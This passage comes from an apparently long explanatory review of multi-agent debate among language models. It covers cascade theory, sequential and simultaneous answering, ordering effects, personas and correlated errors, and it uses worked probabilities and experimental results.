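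In their model, a copy checks the arguments for each answer and gives that answer extra weight according to what it finds. This raises the copy's belief in the correct answer above the level produced by counting alone if and only if the correct answer's share of the extra weight is greater than that level. A minority needs more than this to win. If three copies give the same wrong answer, one gives the correct answer, and both answers start with equal weight, the correct answer must gain more extra weight than the wrong one by over two votes' worth.

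To see whether copies do this, Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B on debates in which the first answers included at least one correct and one wrong answer. They changed only the messages a copy read, keeping the question, the copy's own first answer and the set of possible answers fixed. In one test, the copy read either correct reasoning or equally long wrong reasoning, with all stated answers removed. On both question sets, both models favoured the correct answer more after reading the correct reasoning than after reading the wrong reasoning. The smallest of the four average differences corresponds to multiplying the odds of the correct answer by about seven.

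This shows that reasons influence the copies, but not that the copies can tell good reasons from bad. A copy that believed everything it read would also lean towards the correct answer after correct reasoning and away from it after wrong reasoning. To show that copies recognise the truth, a test would have to find that correct reasoning moves them further towards the right answer than wrong reasoning moves them towards the wrong one. Another of the tests has the same problem. Three messages supporting the correct answer raised average accuracy from 0.325 to 0.655, but messages supporting a wrong answer might have been just as persuasive.

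Results from whole debates are better evidence. Zhao and colleagues compared a vote among 20 separate samples from one model with a debate among four copies. The debates ran for up to five rounds, and the comparison used the majority answer after the third. Over eight sets of questions, ordinary debate averaged 74.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B, against 71.6 per cent for the 20-sample vote. For OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 60.1 and 58.2 per cent. The 20-sample vote is a harder baseline for debate to beat than a vote among four first answers would be.

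Most of Qwen's gain from debate, however, came from one set of 60 questions on moral topics, where debate scored 50 per cent and the vote 30. On the other seven sets, debate was ahead by only 0.8 points on average. OLMo did worse with debate on both sets of competition mathematics, losing three points on MATH-500, although mathematical answers should be among the easiest to check. A correct answer in the group is evidently not enough if the other copies fail to recognise it.

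Zhao and colleagues also checked whether their gains came from the debate or from a final judging step that can overrule the vote. Applied to the first answers, the judging step raised average accuracy only from 76.1 to 76.4 per cent. Applied after three rounds of debate, it gave 78.5 per cent, so the debate contributed about two points. But some of the groups in this test were made up of versions of a model slightly altered by adding random noise to its parameters, so these averages are not for exact copies alone.

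In tests of such altered groups, the groups also lost correct answers during debate. In one group based on Qwen3-4B, at least one member had the correct answer on 84.0 per cent of questions at the start, but on only 76.3 per cent after five rounds. Majority accuracy rose from 72.3 to 76.3 per cent over those rounds, so by the end the majority was right whenever any member was, and a later vote or judge had no other correct answers to recover. Stopping earlier would have left more correct answers in the group but also more disagreement about which to choose.

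Whether debate helps may depend on the model's ability. Zhao and colleagues found no gain from successive rounds with Qwen2.5-3B, as Choi and colleagues' theorem would predict, but a persistent gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. Comparing two models cannot show whether the difference comes from size, training or something else.

### Training copies to debate

If ordinary training does not teach a model to judge other solutions, special training might. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the model of Choi and colleagues by adding what they call a private critique, meaning the agent's own assessment of the arguments it has read. Suppose that the critique adds a total weight m to the agent's belief, of which b goes to the correct answer on average. If N answers each add a weight of 1 and the symmetry condition still holds, then

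expected new p = (Ap + b + Np) / (A + m + N) = p + (b − mp) / (A + m + N)

If the share of the critique's weight that goes to the correct answer equals the agent's current belief in that answer, then b = mp and the belief is again a martingale. If the share is larger, the agent's expected belief in the correct answer rises.

In the urn example, A is 1 and p is 0.6. If the critique adds a weight of 1, with 0.8 of it on the correct answer, each copy's expected accuracy rises to 0.64 after one round. Majority accuracy becomes 0.683, compared with 0.648 for the first-round vote. A critique that put only 0.6 on the correct answer would leave each copy's accuracy unchanged and lower the majority's to 0.633. The critique has to put about 0.66 on the correct answer to match the first-round vote, so a small amount of judgment can make up for the independence that three copies lose in one round.

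Later rounds bring smaller gains because each new critique moves the belief less as the total A grows. With the same critique, expected accuracy rises by four points in the first round but by less than two in the second. Liu and colleagues prove that if the critique keeps a constant advantage, the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The copies also read increasingly similar material, and their answers become more correlated. This may explain why accuracy in debates often rises at first and then declines, as it did in most of Liu and colleagues' tests.

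The method trains a model on disagreements among its own answers. The model answers a mathematics problem several times, then sees two of its solutions and answers again. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which makes rewarded responses more likely, rewards correct answers in each round. In the more successful version, one solution supports the model's most common answer and the other supports its second most common. Their order is random, so the model cannot succeed just by always choosing the first one.

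Liu and colleagues compared this version with the same reinforcement learning without the debate exercise. They had five copies debate for one round on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over five runs.

| Model and training | First-round vote | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, for debate | 34.1 | 35.8 |
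| Qwen3-4B-Base, ordinary | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, for debate | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, ordinary | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, for debate | 56.7 | 61.6 |

With ordinary training, debate added almost nothing to the vote, which is consistent with Choi and colleagues. With training for debate, it added between 1.7 and 4.9 points, and the two larger models gained the most. The gains came mostly from the harder competitions. On MATH-500, where the first-round vote was right about 88 per cent of the time, debate raised the largest model's score by only 0.2 points and lowered the middle-sized model's by 1.1. The training and the tests both used mathematics, so the results do not show whether a model would learn to judge arguments about medicine or law.

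These results also do not show that debate is the best use of the extra computation. Five copies debating for one round produce ten answers, so comparing them with a vote among five is uneven. Liu and colleagues also report votes without debate, which used 32 samples on three of the sets and four on MATH-500. For the largest model after training for debate, these votes averaged 65.0 per cent, while five copies debating averaged 61.6 per cent. The votes also averaged higher than debate for the other two models trained this way. On three of the four sets, however, the votes used about three times as many answers as debate, and a vote among ten might have done worse. Learning to debate had also made the model better at answering alone.

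All these experiments used fairly small or old models. The largest openly released one had 32 billion parameters, and the only commercial one was GPT-4. The strongest models of 2026 may be better at finding flaws in another copy's argument, but they may also write more convincing arguments for the mistakes they share.

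## Whether answers should be revealed in turn or all at once

In the debates described so far, the copies wrote their first answers separately. They can also answer one after another, as jurors do when they go round the table, with each copy reading all the earlier answers. The order then matters, because an early answer can influence every later one. Economists studied this arrangement among people long before anyone tried it with language models.

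### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that rational people who choose in turn can end up ignoring most of what they collectively know. In its model, each person has a piece of evidence that nobody else sees and chooses between two options. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Each person tries to choose correctly and tosses a coin if their own evidence and what they infer from the earlier choices are evenly balanced.

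Suppose each signal is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The first voter follows her signal, so the second can infer her signal from her vote. If his own signal agrees with hers, he votes as she did. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If the first two votes match, the third voter copies them whatever her own signal is. The first vote reveals one signal, and the second is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss, but together they outweigh her one signal. Her vote therefore reveals nothing about her signal, so the fourth voter is in the same position and copies too, as does everyone after him. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out, and the third voter is in the same position as the first.

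The first two votes are both right with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48 and both wrong with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28, so they differ with probability 0.24. The same probabilities apply to each later pair until a cascade starts, so in the long run the group settles on the right answer with probability 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 0.632. The table compares these voters' majority accuracy with that of voters who have the same signals but vote by secret ballot.

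| Voters | In turn | Secret ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.630 | 0.683 |
| 9 | 0.631 | 0.733 |
| 25 | 0.632 | 0.846 |
| Unlimited | 0.632 | 1 |

Later voters benefit a little from seeing earlier votes. The last of nine is right 63.1 per cent of the time instead of 60. But the majority of the nine is right no more often than that last voter, and ten percentage points less often than in a secret ballot. Even if each signal is right 80 per cent of the time, the group settles on the wrong answer about 14 per cent of the time, whereas the majority of five such voters in a secret ballot is wrong only 6 per cent of the time.

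A cascade also makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If nine people vote in turn and all agree, the odds that they are right are only 12 to 7, because the last seven votes add no evidence to the first two. Nine matching votes in a secret ballot would give odds of about 38 to 1. Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, it breaks easily. If a new witness, no more reliable than a single voter's signal, publicly contradicts it, the next voter has reason to use her own signal again.

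Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in 1992. As *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes it, people choose a number between 0 and 1 and earn a reward only if it is exactly correct. Some people have no signal. The others have a signal that is either exactly right or worthless, and they do not know which. Since a near miss earns nothing, a person may do better to copy someone else's number than to adjust it slightly. The group can therefore settle on a wrong number even though there are infinitely many possible answers. Mathematics problems with a single numerical answer reward people in the same all-or-nothing way.

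### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. Participants took turns privately seeing a draw from one of the urns and publicly predicting which urn it came from, and they earned money for correct predictions. When the early predictions coincided, it was rational for later participants to follow them regardless of their own draw. Cascades formed in most of the periods in which early predictions coincided in this way.

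In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the experiment and extended it to groups that decide by majority and to people rewarded for conforming. They observed substantial cascades. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a field experiment in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade also followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

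However, matching answers do not prove that a cascade has occurred. In a cascade, no private signal a person might receive would change their choice. People may also act alike when strong enough evidence would still change their choices, which economists call herd behaviour. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two by asking participants for their beliefs as well as their choices.

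### What limits a cascade

Cascades form because a vote reveals little of the evidence behind it. If the voters in the example disclosed their signals as well as their votes, the ninth could count all nine signals and be right with probability 0.733, the same as for a secret ballot. With enough voters, the later ones would almost certainly be right. But this works only if people report evidence that contradicts their own vote, as a juror would have to do if she followed the earlier speakers despite what she saw.

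Voters who trust their own information also help the group. If everyone follows their own signal when the evidence is balanced, instead of tossing a coin, the group settles on the right answer 69 per cent of the time. If people are so stubborn that they copy others only when one answer leads by three votes, the figure rises to 77 per cent. Later voters benefit at the expense of the stubborn ones. Someone whose signal opposes a two-vote lead would be right 60 per cent of the time by following the lead, but only 40 per cent by defying it. Bikhchandani and colleagues likewise argue that overconfidence can improve a group's decisions by revealing more private information.

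The voters in the model care only about being right themselves. If they cared about the majority being right, they could agree to ignore what they had heard and vote according to their own signals. The majority of nine would then be right with probability 0.733, even though they voted aloud.

Cascades are less of a risk when some voters have much stronger evidence than others. Two matching votes then need not start a cascade, and a well-informed later voter can break one. But if the number of possible signals is finite, a cascade still starts eventually. Allowing more possible answers may help more. If jurors state a probability of guilt instead of a verdict, for instance, each answer can shift slightly with the juror's own evidence, so later jurors can infer something about that evidence.

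It also matters who speaks first. Suppose one voter's signal is right 61 per cent of the time and everyone else's 60 per cent. If that voter goes first, everyone after her defers to her, so the group is right only 61 per cent of the time. If she goes second, she follows her own signal even when it conflicts with the first vote, so her vote always reveals it, and the group's long-run accuracy is about 67 per cent. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, and that some modern courts, including those of the US Navy, have a similar rule.

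### Disclosure rules for model agents

For copies of a language model, the nearest thing to a private signal is the answer each would have given alone. A juror who joins a cascade still remembers her own evidence and can report it later. But a copy that reads another's answer before starting work never produces an unaided answer, and the only way to find out what that answer might have been is to run the model again without the other messages.

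Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, list three common ways for agents to communicate: one by one, simultaneously, and simultaneously with a summariser. A designer can also record private answers before any exchange. The table shows how many of the first answers in a group of n copies are independent given the question.

| Protocol | Read before the first answer | Read afterwards | Independent answers |
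|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | All earlier answers | Everything so far | 1 |
| Simultaneous | Nothing from the others | The others' latest answers | n |
| Simultaneous with a summariser | Nothing from the others | A summary of the answers | n |
| Private answers first | Nothing from the others | Depends on the exchange | n |

A summariser saves space in each copy's context. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a review of 151 debate designs by Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), found a summariser in 21.9 per cent of them. But the summary can become a new common cause. If it leaves out the one correct argument, every copy that relies on it loses that argument.

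If copies answered one by one and treated earlier answers as the voters in the cascade model do, they would gain less from voting on easier questions but also lose less on misleading ones. On a question where each copy alone is right 60 per cent of the time, nine copies would be right ten percentage points less often than in a silent vote, as the table of voters shows. On a misleading question, where each is right only 40 per cent of the time, they would settle on the right answer about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for a silent vote. Real models may not follow this rule, so experiments are needed to measure how much they defer to earlier answers.

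### The advantage of speaking first

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured this in debates between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their last answers decided the result. The researchers tested ten pairs of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, mathematics and other academic subjects. They changed only whether the stronger model spoke before or after the two weaker ones.

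To measure influence, they also asked each model to answer on its own. They then selected the questions on which the two models' separate answers differed and the debate ended with one of those answers, about 45 per cent of all the questions.

| | Stronger model first | Stronger model last |
|---|---|---|
| Debates ending with its answer, where the models differed | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy of the final majority | 68.8% | 66.4% |

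Speaking first gave the stronger model 21 points more influence but raised the group's accuracy by only 2.3 points. The change in influence affected roughly one question in ten, so many of the answers the stronger model failed to defend when it spoke last must have been wrong. Speaking last was less of a disadvantage when the models differed more in ability.

The group did better here when the best-informed agent spoke first, although cascade theory might suggest putting it last. This is probably because the models differed widely in ability. On their own, the stronger models were right 62.3 per cent of the time and the weaker ones 41.3 per cent, so the group had little to gain from keeping the weaker models' judgment independent. The weaker models evidently did more than copy, however, because even the less successful order beat the stronger model alone. Some of that gain may have come from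 answering four times, since there was no reflection control.

Xu and colleagues also instructed the stronger model to be disagreeable when it answered last, which raised its influence by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. Instructing it to be agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. When they instructed the stronger model to be disagreeable and the weaker agents to be agreeable, the stronger model's influence rose further, but accuracy was lower than when they changed the stronger model alone. As in the cascade model, some resistance to earlier answers helps, but a group can lose useful information by deferring too readily to its strongest member.

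All of these debates were sequential, so they do not show whether sequential or simultaneous answers are more accurate. They also provide little evidence about debates between exact copies of one model, where there is no stronger agent to put first. Yet 81.5 per cent of the debate designs in Motger and colleagues' review used the same model for all the agents in at least some debates.

### The same models under two protocols

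*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compares synchronous debates, in which models answer each round at the same time, with round-robin debates, in which they answer in turn. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models chose among five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was. They debated for up to four rounds and stopped as soon as they agreed.

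The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the experiment measures influence, not accuracy. The models agreed clearly more often when they spoke in turn. When two models debated synchronously, they never reached agreement on between 9 and 17 per cent of dilemmas. When all three debated in turn, they agreed on almost every dilemma.

The effect of order varied greatly between models. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, they agreed only 40 per cent of the time, less than the 66 per cent when they answered separately. Claude apparently did not adopt GPT-4.1's answers, and may even have moved away from them.

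To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the verdicts. Each time another agent had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing it rose by a factor of 9.2. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise have been equally likely to choose either of two verdicts, seeing one of them first would make it choose that one about 90 per cent of the time. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, practically no effect, for Claude. In further debates, an earlier verdict roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek-V3.2 would give the same one.

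GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when it had already given its own verdict. In synchronous debates, it changed that verdict on only 3.1 per cent of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6 per cent against Gemini. The same model can therefore keep to its own view or defer to another model's, depending on whether it answers before or after reading the other's answer. All three models are now old, and the researchers ran each debate only once, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

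### Position within a simultaneous round

Even when agents answer at the same time, the software has to put their messages in some order before the agents read them. Zhang and colleagues found that later messages had more influence, whether they were right or wrong. They had ten copies of a model debate for one round and compared several ways of ordering the first answers. Putting the correct answers last raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on a set of logic puzzles from 41.2 to 64.0 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the same puzzles rose only from 87.2 to 90.4 per cent.

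This arrangement requires knowing the correct answer in advance. In a practical version, the researchers put the answers shared by most copies last. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on the puzzles rose to 50.0 per cent, still below the 54.0 per cent it achieved through self-consistency, without debate. Putting the popular answer in the most influential place also favours an answer that is already winning, so it cannot be expected to help when only a minority is correct.

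The evidence on position is mixed. Batra and colleagues found that moving a message within the prompt made almost no difference in debates among three copies of a model. Position may matter more when a model reads nine other messages than when it reads two, or some models may be more sensitive to position than others.

A later message can carry more weight in a simultaneous round even though the first speaker has more influence in a sequential debate. In a simultaneous round, the agents have already written all the messages, so the order affects only how a reader weighs them. In a sequential debate, the first answer also shapes what the other agents write, so the last agent may face several arguments for the first agent's answer.

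If every copy reads the messages in the same order, any bias towards the last one pushes them all in the same direction. Shuffling the order separately for each copy would stop the bias from favouring one answer throughout the group, though each copy would still be biased. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between a random order and a fixed one, so the benefit is probably small unless the fixed order favours a wrong answer.

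### The case for speaking in turn

Speaking in turn has an advantage when agents can build on one another's work. If the first copy solves most of a long problem but makes a mistake near the end, the second can correct that step instead of starting again. Copies that work separately must each solve the whole problem.

Later speakers can also act as checkers. Suppose that a first copy is right 60 per cent of the time. A second copy rejects half of all wrong answers and a tenth of right ones, and replaces each rejected answer with a fresh attempt that is right 60 per cent of the time. The answer is then right 69.6 per cent of the time. A third copy doing the same raises this to 75.9 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent for a silent vote among three copies. The last speaker's answer is taken as the group's answer, because counting votes would give the unchecked first answer as much weight as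 the final one. If the copies rejected right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would stay at 60 per cent however many copies checked.

Another argument for speaking in turn is that agents often agree sooner, so a debate that stops at agreement needs fewer calls to the models. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiment, about 90 per cent of the two-model debates in which Gemini spoke second ended after one answer from each model. But the saving depends on the order in which the models speak, as the debates in which Claude spoke second show. Agents that take turns also have to wait for one another instead of running in parallel.

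Early stopping doesn't require agents to read each other's answers, either. In the cascade model with a competence of 0.6, a group that stops as soon as a cascade begins uses 2.6 voters on average and is right 63.2 per cent of the time. Software could instead draw answers one at a time, without showing them to the other copies, and stop when two agree. With two possible answers, this takes 2.5 draws on average and at most three, and is right 64.8 per cent of the time. For short questions with fixed answers, hiding the answers can therefore give higher accuracy with fewer draws. Revealing answers in turn is worthwhile only if agents check or build on them.

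### What simultaneous answers protect

When all answers are revealed at once, no copy can read another's answer before giving its first one. A majority vote over these first answers is therefore a self-consistency vote. If the software stores them, someone can later check whether the debate changed the result and in which direction.

The protection ends once the copies read the messages. Their second-round answers all depend on the first-round answers, even if the copies again write at the same time without seeing each other's new answers. A secret ballot after a jury's discussion has the same limitation. If one persuasive mistake appeared in the first round, all the copies have now read it, and further rounds tend to bring their answers closer together.

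A designer can therefore collect private answers first and then let the copies speak in turn. Early speakers may have too much influence on the discussion, but they cannot change the stored vote. GPT-4.1's tendency to keep a verdict suggests that answering before the discussion may also make some models less likely to follow the others, which would be a disadvantage if their first answer was wrong.

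## Whether diversity can be engineered

Collecting private answers first keeps copies from influencing one another, but it doesn't make them less alike. To make them differ, a designer can vary their prompts, give them different characters to play, use different models or supply different evidence. Each method removes one cause of shared errors but leaves others.

### The argument for varied groups

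The best-known mathematical argument for variety comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page, in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, each solver improves a proposed solution by a fixed method until the method can improve it no further. Members of a group take turns, each starting from the best solution so far. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution, but that at least one solver can improve any given solution short of the best. They prove that if the pool of solvers is large enough, a large group drawn from it at random will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individual performers.

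The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. A very large pool contains many copies of each solver, so the group of best performers consists entirely of copies of the best one, which all get stuck in the same places. The large random group almost certainly includes every kind of solver, and Hong and Page assume that one of them can always make progress. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a little variety outweighs a clear advantage in ability.

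For language models, the comparison with copies of one solver is realistic, but Hong and Page's assumption that solvers never replace a solution with a worse one often isn't. It implies that every solver can tell which of two solutions is better. That suits problems with checkable answers, such as code that either passes its tests or fails them, but in a majority vote a correct answer given by only one voter loses.

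### Different prompts

On any one question, copies with the same prompt already answer independently. They share the same probability of giving each answer, so a different prompt can help only by changing those probabilities. Suppose one prompt leads a model to the correct answer 40 per cent of the time and to the wrong answer X 50 per cent of the time. Another prompt also leads it to the correct answer 40 per cent of the time, but to a different wrong answer, Y, 50 per cent of the time. A large vote under either prompt picks the wrong answer. If half the copies use each prompt, the correct answer gets 40 per cent of the votes and X and Y get 25 per cent each, so the vote is right. But if X is the most common answer under both prompts, perhaps because of something the model learned in training, mixing them doesn't help.

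*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested mixed prompts in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems attempt 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system made eight attempts at each problem with gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model, and chose an answer by weighted vote. In the mixed versions, some attempts used other strategies, such as trying small cases first, working backwards, or classifying the problem and applying standard techniques.

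| Attempts with the original prompt | Attempts with other strategies | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| 5 | 3 | 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 38 |

The experiment found no benefit from mixing, but it doesn't show that mixing did harm. Nitarach concludes that more variety steadily lowers the score. However, each mixed score comes from a single run, and all three are within one standard deviation (1.7 problems) of the original average.

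One likely reason is that the other strategies were weaker. When all eight attempts used the same one of them, the system solved 36 to 39 problems, so any benefit from different errors had to make up for lower competence. Nitarach also argues that random sampling at a high temperature already varies the model's reasoning enough. The evidence for this is thin. At a lower temperature, where varied prompts should matter more, an equal mix solved 36 problems and the original prompt solved 38, again in single runs.

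Nitarach reports negative correlations between attempts as further evidence, but the formula behind them is faulty. It estimates competence and correlation from the same votes on a single problem, so it gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts whatever the model does. The choice of model made a much clearer difference. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved only 31 problems on average with eight attempts.

### Personas

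A persona is a character or occupation assigned to a model in its prompt. Different personas give copies of a model different contexts, but the trained model is still a common cause of their answers. If the model has learned a false date for a battle, it will probably give that date whether it is playing a historian or a lawyer. Motger and colleagues found that designers usually assign personas by hand and rarely test their effect separately from the rest of the debate.

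Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, did test it, using 23 openly released models, most of them small. They wrote 50 unconventional personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, they picked the three personas whose descriptions differed most in the model's internal representation. Three copies of the model, each with one of these personas, debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The researchers compared this debate with one among three copies without personas and with a vote among nine separate samples. The table shows average accuracy on arithmetic, school mathematics, academic knowledge and common sense.

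| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent | 80.4 |
| Debate with personas | 81.9 |
| Debate without personas | 84.4 |
| Vote among nine samples | 84.8 |

Ferreira and colleagues also tested teams with nearly identical personas to find out whether variety caused the loss. These teams did even worse, scoring 4.3 points below ordinary debate on school mathematics and 7.3 points below it on common sense. The harm therefore came from having a persona at all, and variety reduced it slightly. But copies with very different personas disagreed in their first answers no more often than copies with similar ones, so varying the personas didn't produce the intended disagreement.

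The penalty was smaller for more capable models. With the largest model, Llama-4-Scout, debate with personas beat the nine-sample vote on academic knowledge (87 to 83 per cent) and common sense (91 to 89). With only 100 questions in each set, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Other comparisons also favour plain resampling. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), about 1,200 agents with different personas judged images of city scenes. The most common answer from five runs without a persona did as well as or better than the persona agents on all four versions of the task. The comparison is imperfect because the numbers were unequal, but having more agents should have favoured the personas.

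Personas also produce less variation than one might expect. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found less variation among 30 model responses than among people, even when each response was given a different persona. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model with a given persona mostly gives the same answer when asked an opinion question repeatedly. Changing superficial features, such as where the persona appears in the prompt, made the answers more varied. But this variation comes from the model's sensitivity to presentation and gives the group no new knowledge.

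Personas can be useful when variety is the goal. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the spread of opinion in public surveys. When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question 300 times without a persona, its answers hardly varied and matched the survey results less well than answers from groups with personas. In a vote on a factual question, however, variety helps only if it moves votes towards the correct answer.

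### Different models

Using different models removes the most obvious common cause of error, a single set of parameters. Errors can still be correlated if the models' training data or methods overlap, or if a question misleads nearly everyone.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. The models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on a leaderboard of 71 models and 42 per cent of the time on one of 349. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on errors more often. But accurate models tended to share errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

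Comparing models with random guessers makes the models look unusually alike, but people would also agree on errors more often than random guessers, because they too fall for plausible wrong options. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the pattern among accurate models, because two models that both answer correctly when the key is wrong appear to share an error.

The accuracy of a vote also depends on how often models fail on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and their most common label counted as correct.

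The average correlation between the models' results was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent voters. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families. When Kohli kept just the best model from each family, the remaining seven counted as 1.9 independent voters.

Some of this correlation arises because certain items are hard for everyone. To account for that, Kohli drew ten human labels for each item and estimated that ten people would count as 5.8 independent voters. The models were more alike than people on the same items, although the comparison favors people because their labels define the correct answer. On items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the errors came from calling a pair of sentences contradictory when most people hadn't. The models may share a stricter idea of contradiction, which would affect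 all their votes even if they understood the sentences perfectly.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The table compares the models' majority vote with Kohli's results on three collections of language questions.

| Test | Average model (%) | Majority vote (%) | Best single model (%) |
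|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, MNLI | 67.5 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Sentence relations, SNLI | – | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Plausible explanations, AlphaNLI | – | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Colombian law | 74.6 | 84.3 | 90.5 |

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models make the same mistakes. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. But the paper compares the vote with the best single model, which is a demanding standard because a user has to know in advance which model that is. The vote was almost ten points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15 models.

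Besides shared errors, the vote fell short of the best model because it gave the weakest model as much influence as the strongest, although the models' accuracy ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 per cent. Manrique and colleagues point out that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which they take as a sign that the group knows the answers. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right on 98.7 per cent of questions.

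### When a weaker voter helps

Weak voters can lower a panel's accuracy even when their errors are independent. Suppose that a model with a competence of 0.9 on yes-or-no questions votes with two weaker models of competence 0.7, and that all three err independently. The weaker models correctly outvote the strong one on 4.9 per cent of questions (0.1 × 0.7²) and wrongly outvote it on 8.1 per cent (0.9 × 0.3²). Majority accuracy is therefore 0.868, below the strong model's own 0.9. The weaker models improve on the strong model's accuracy only if their competence exceeds 0.75. At 0.8, for example, majority accuracy would be 0.928.

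A weaker voter is most useful where the others disagree. Suppose that two similar models each have a competence of 0.8. They are both right on 72 per cent of yes-or-no questions, both wrong on 12 per cent and divided on 16 per cent. A third voter affects the result only on the divided questions. If it is right on a fraction d of those, then

Majority accuracy = 0.72 + 0.16 d

The third voter improves on a single model only if d is above one half. Its competence on the other questions makes no difference.

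| Third voter's overall competence | Correct when the first two disagree | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 75% | 0.840 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.800 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 0.784 |

The least competent of these three candidates is the best addition, because it does well exactly where the panel's other members are divided. Adding the candidate with a competence of 0.75 makes the panel worse.

Low correlation alone is a poor reason to add a model, because a model can also lower the correlation by being wrong where the others are right. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) replaced copies of Llama-3.1-8B with a mix of that model and Qwen2.5-7B. The correlation between voters' results fell by 0.175, but the accuracy of their vote rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

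### Mixed models in debate

A mixed group can vote or debate, so a fair test of debate compares it with a vote by the same models. Ferreira and colleagues did this for 80 teams of three different models. Each team debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote among nine separate answers from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4 per cent and the vote 89.4 per cent. The gap was almost the same on a second sample of questions.

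Yet the mixed teams corrected themselves more often than teams of copies, overturning 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities compared with 42.9 per cent. A mixed team's minority may include a stronger model, or one that doesn't share the others' mistake. But the vote among nine answers benefited from the same differences without any debate. In 19 cases, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten points after a debate. In these cases, debate improved on the best member by an average of 13.5 points, and the vote by 16.4.

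A team's accuracy depended mainly on how good its members were. Debates among three strong models averaged 93.7 per cent accuracy, while debates among three weak ones averaged 75.6 per cent. Debate got its best results with larger mixed teams. With five agents drawn from four models, debate was about as accurate as a vote among 15 answers.

Technical faults can distort such comparisons. In the tests with copies, long transcripts sometimes left a model no room to write its final answer, and the software marked the empty answer wrong. Debate among copies appeared 1.8 points less accurate than the matching vote before Ferreira and colleagues fixed this, and practically equal afterwards.

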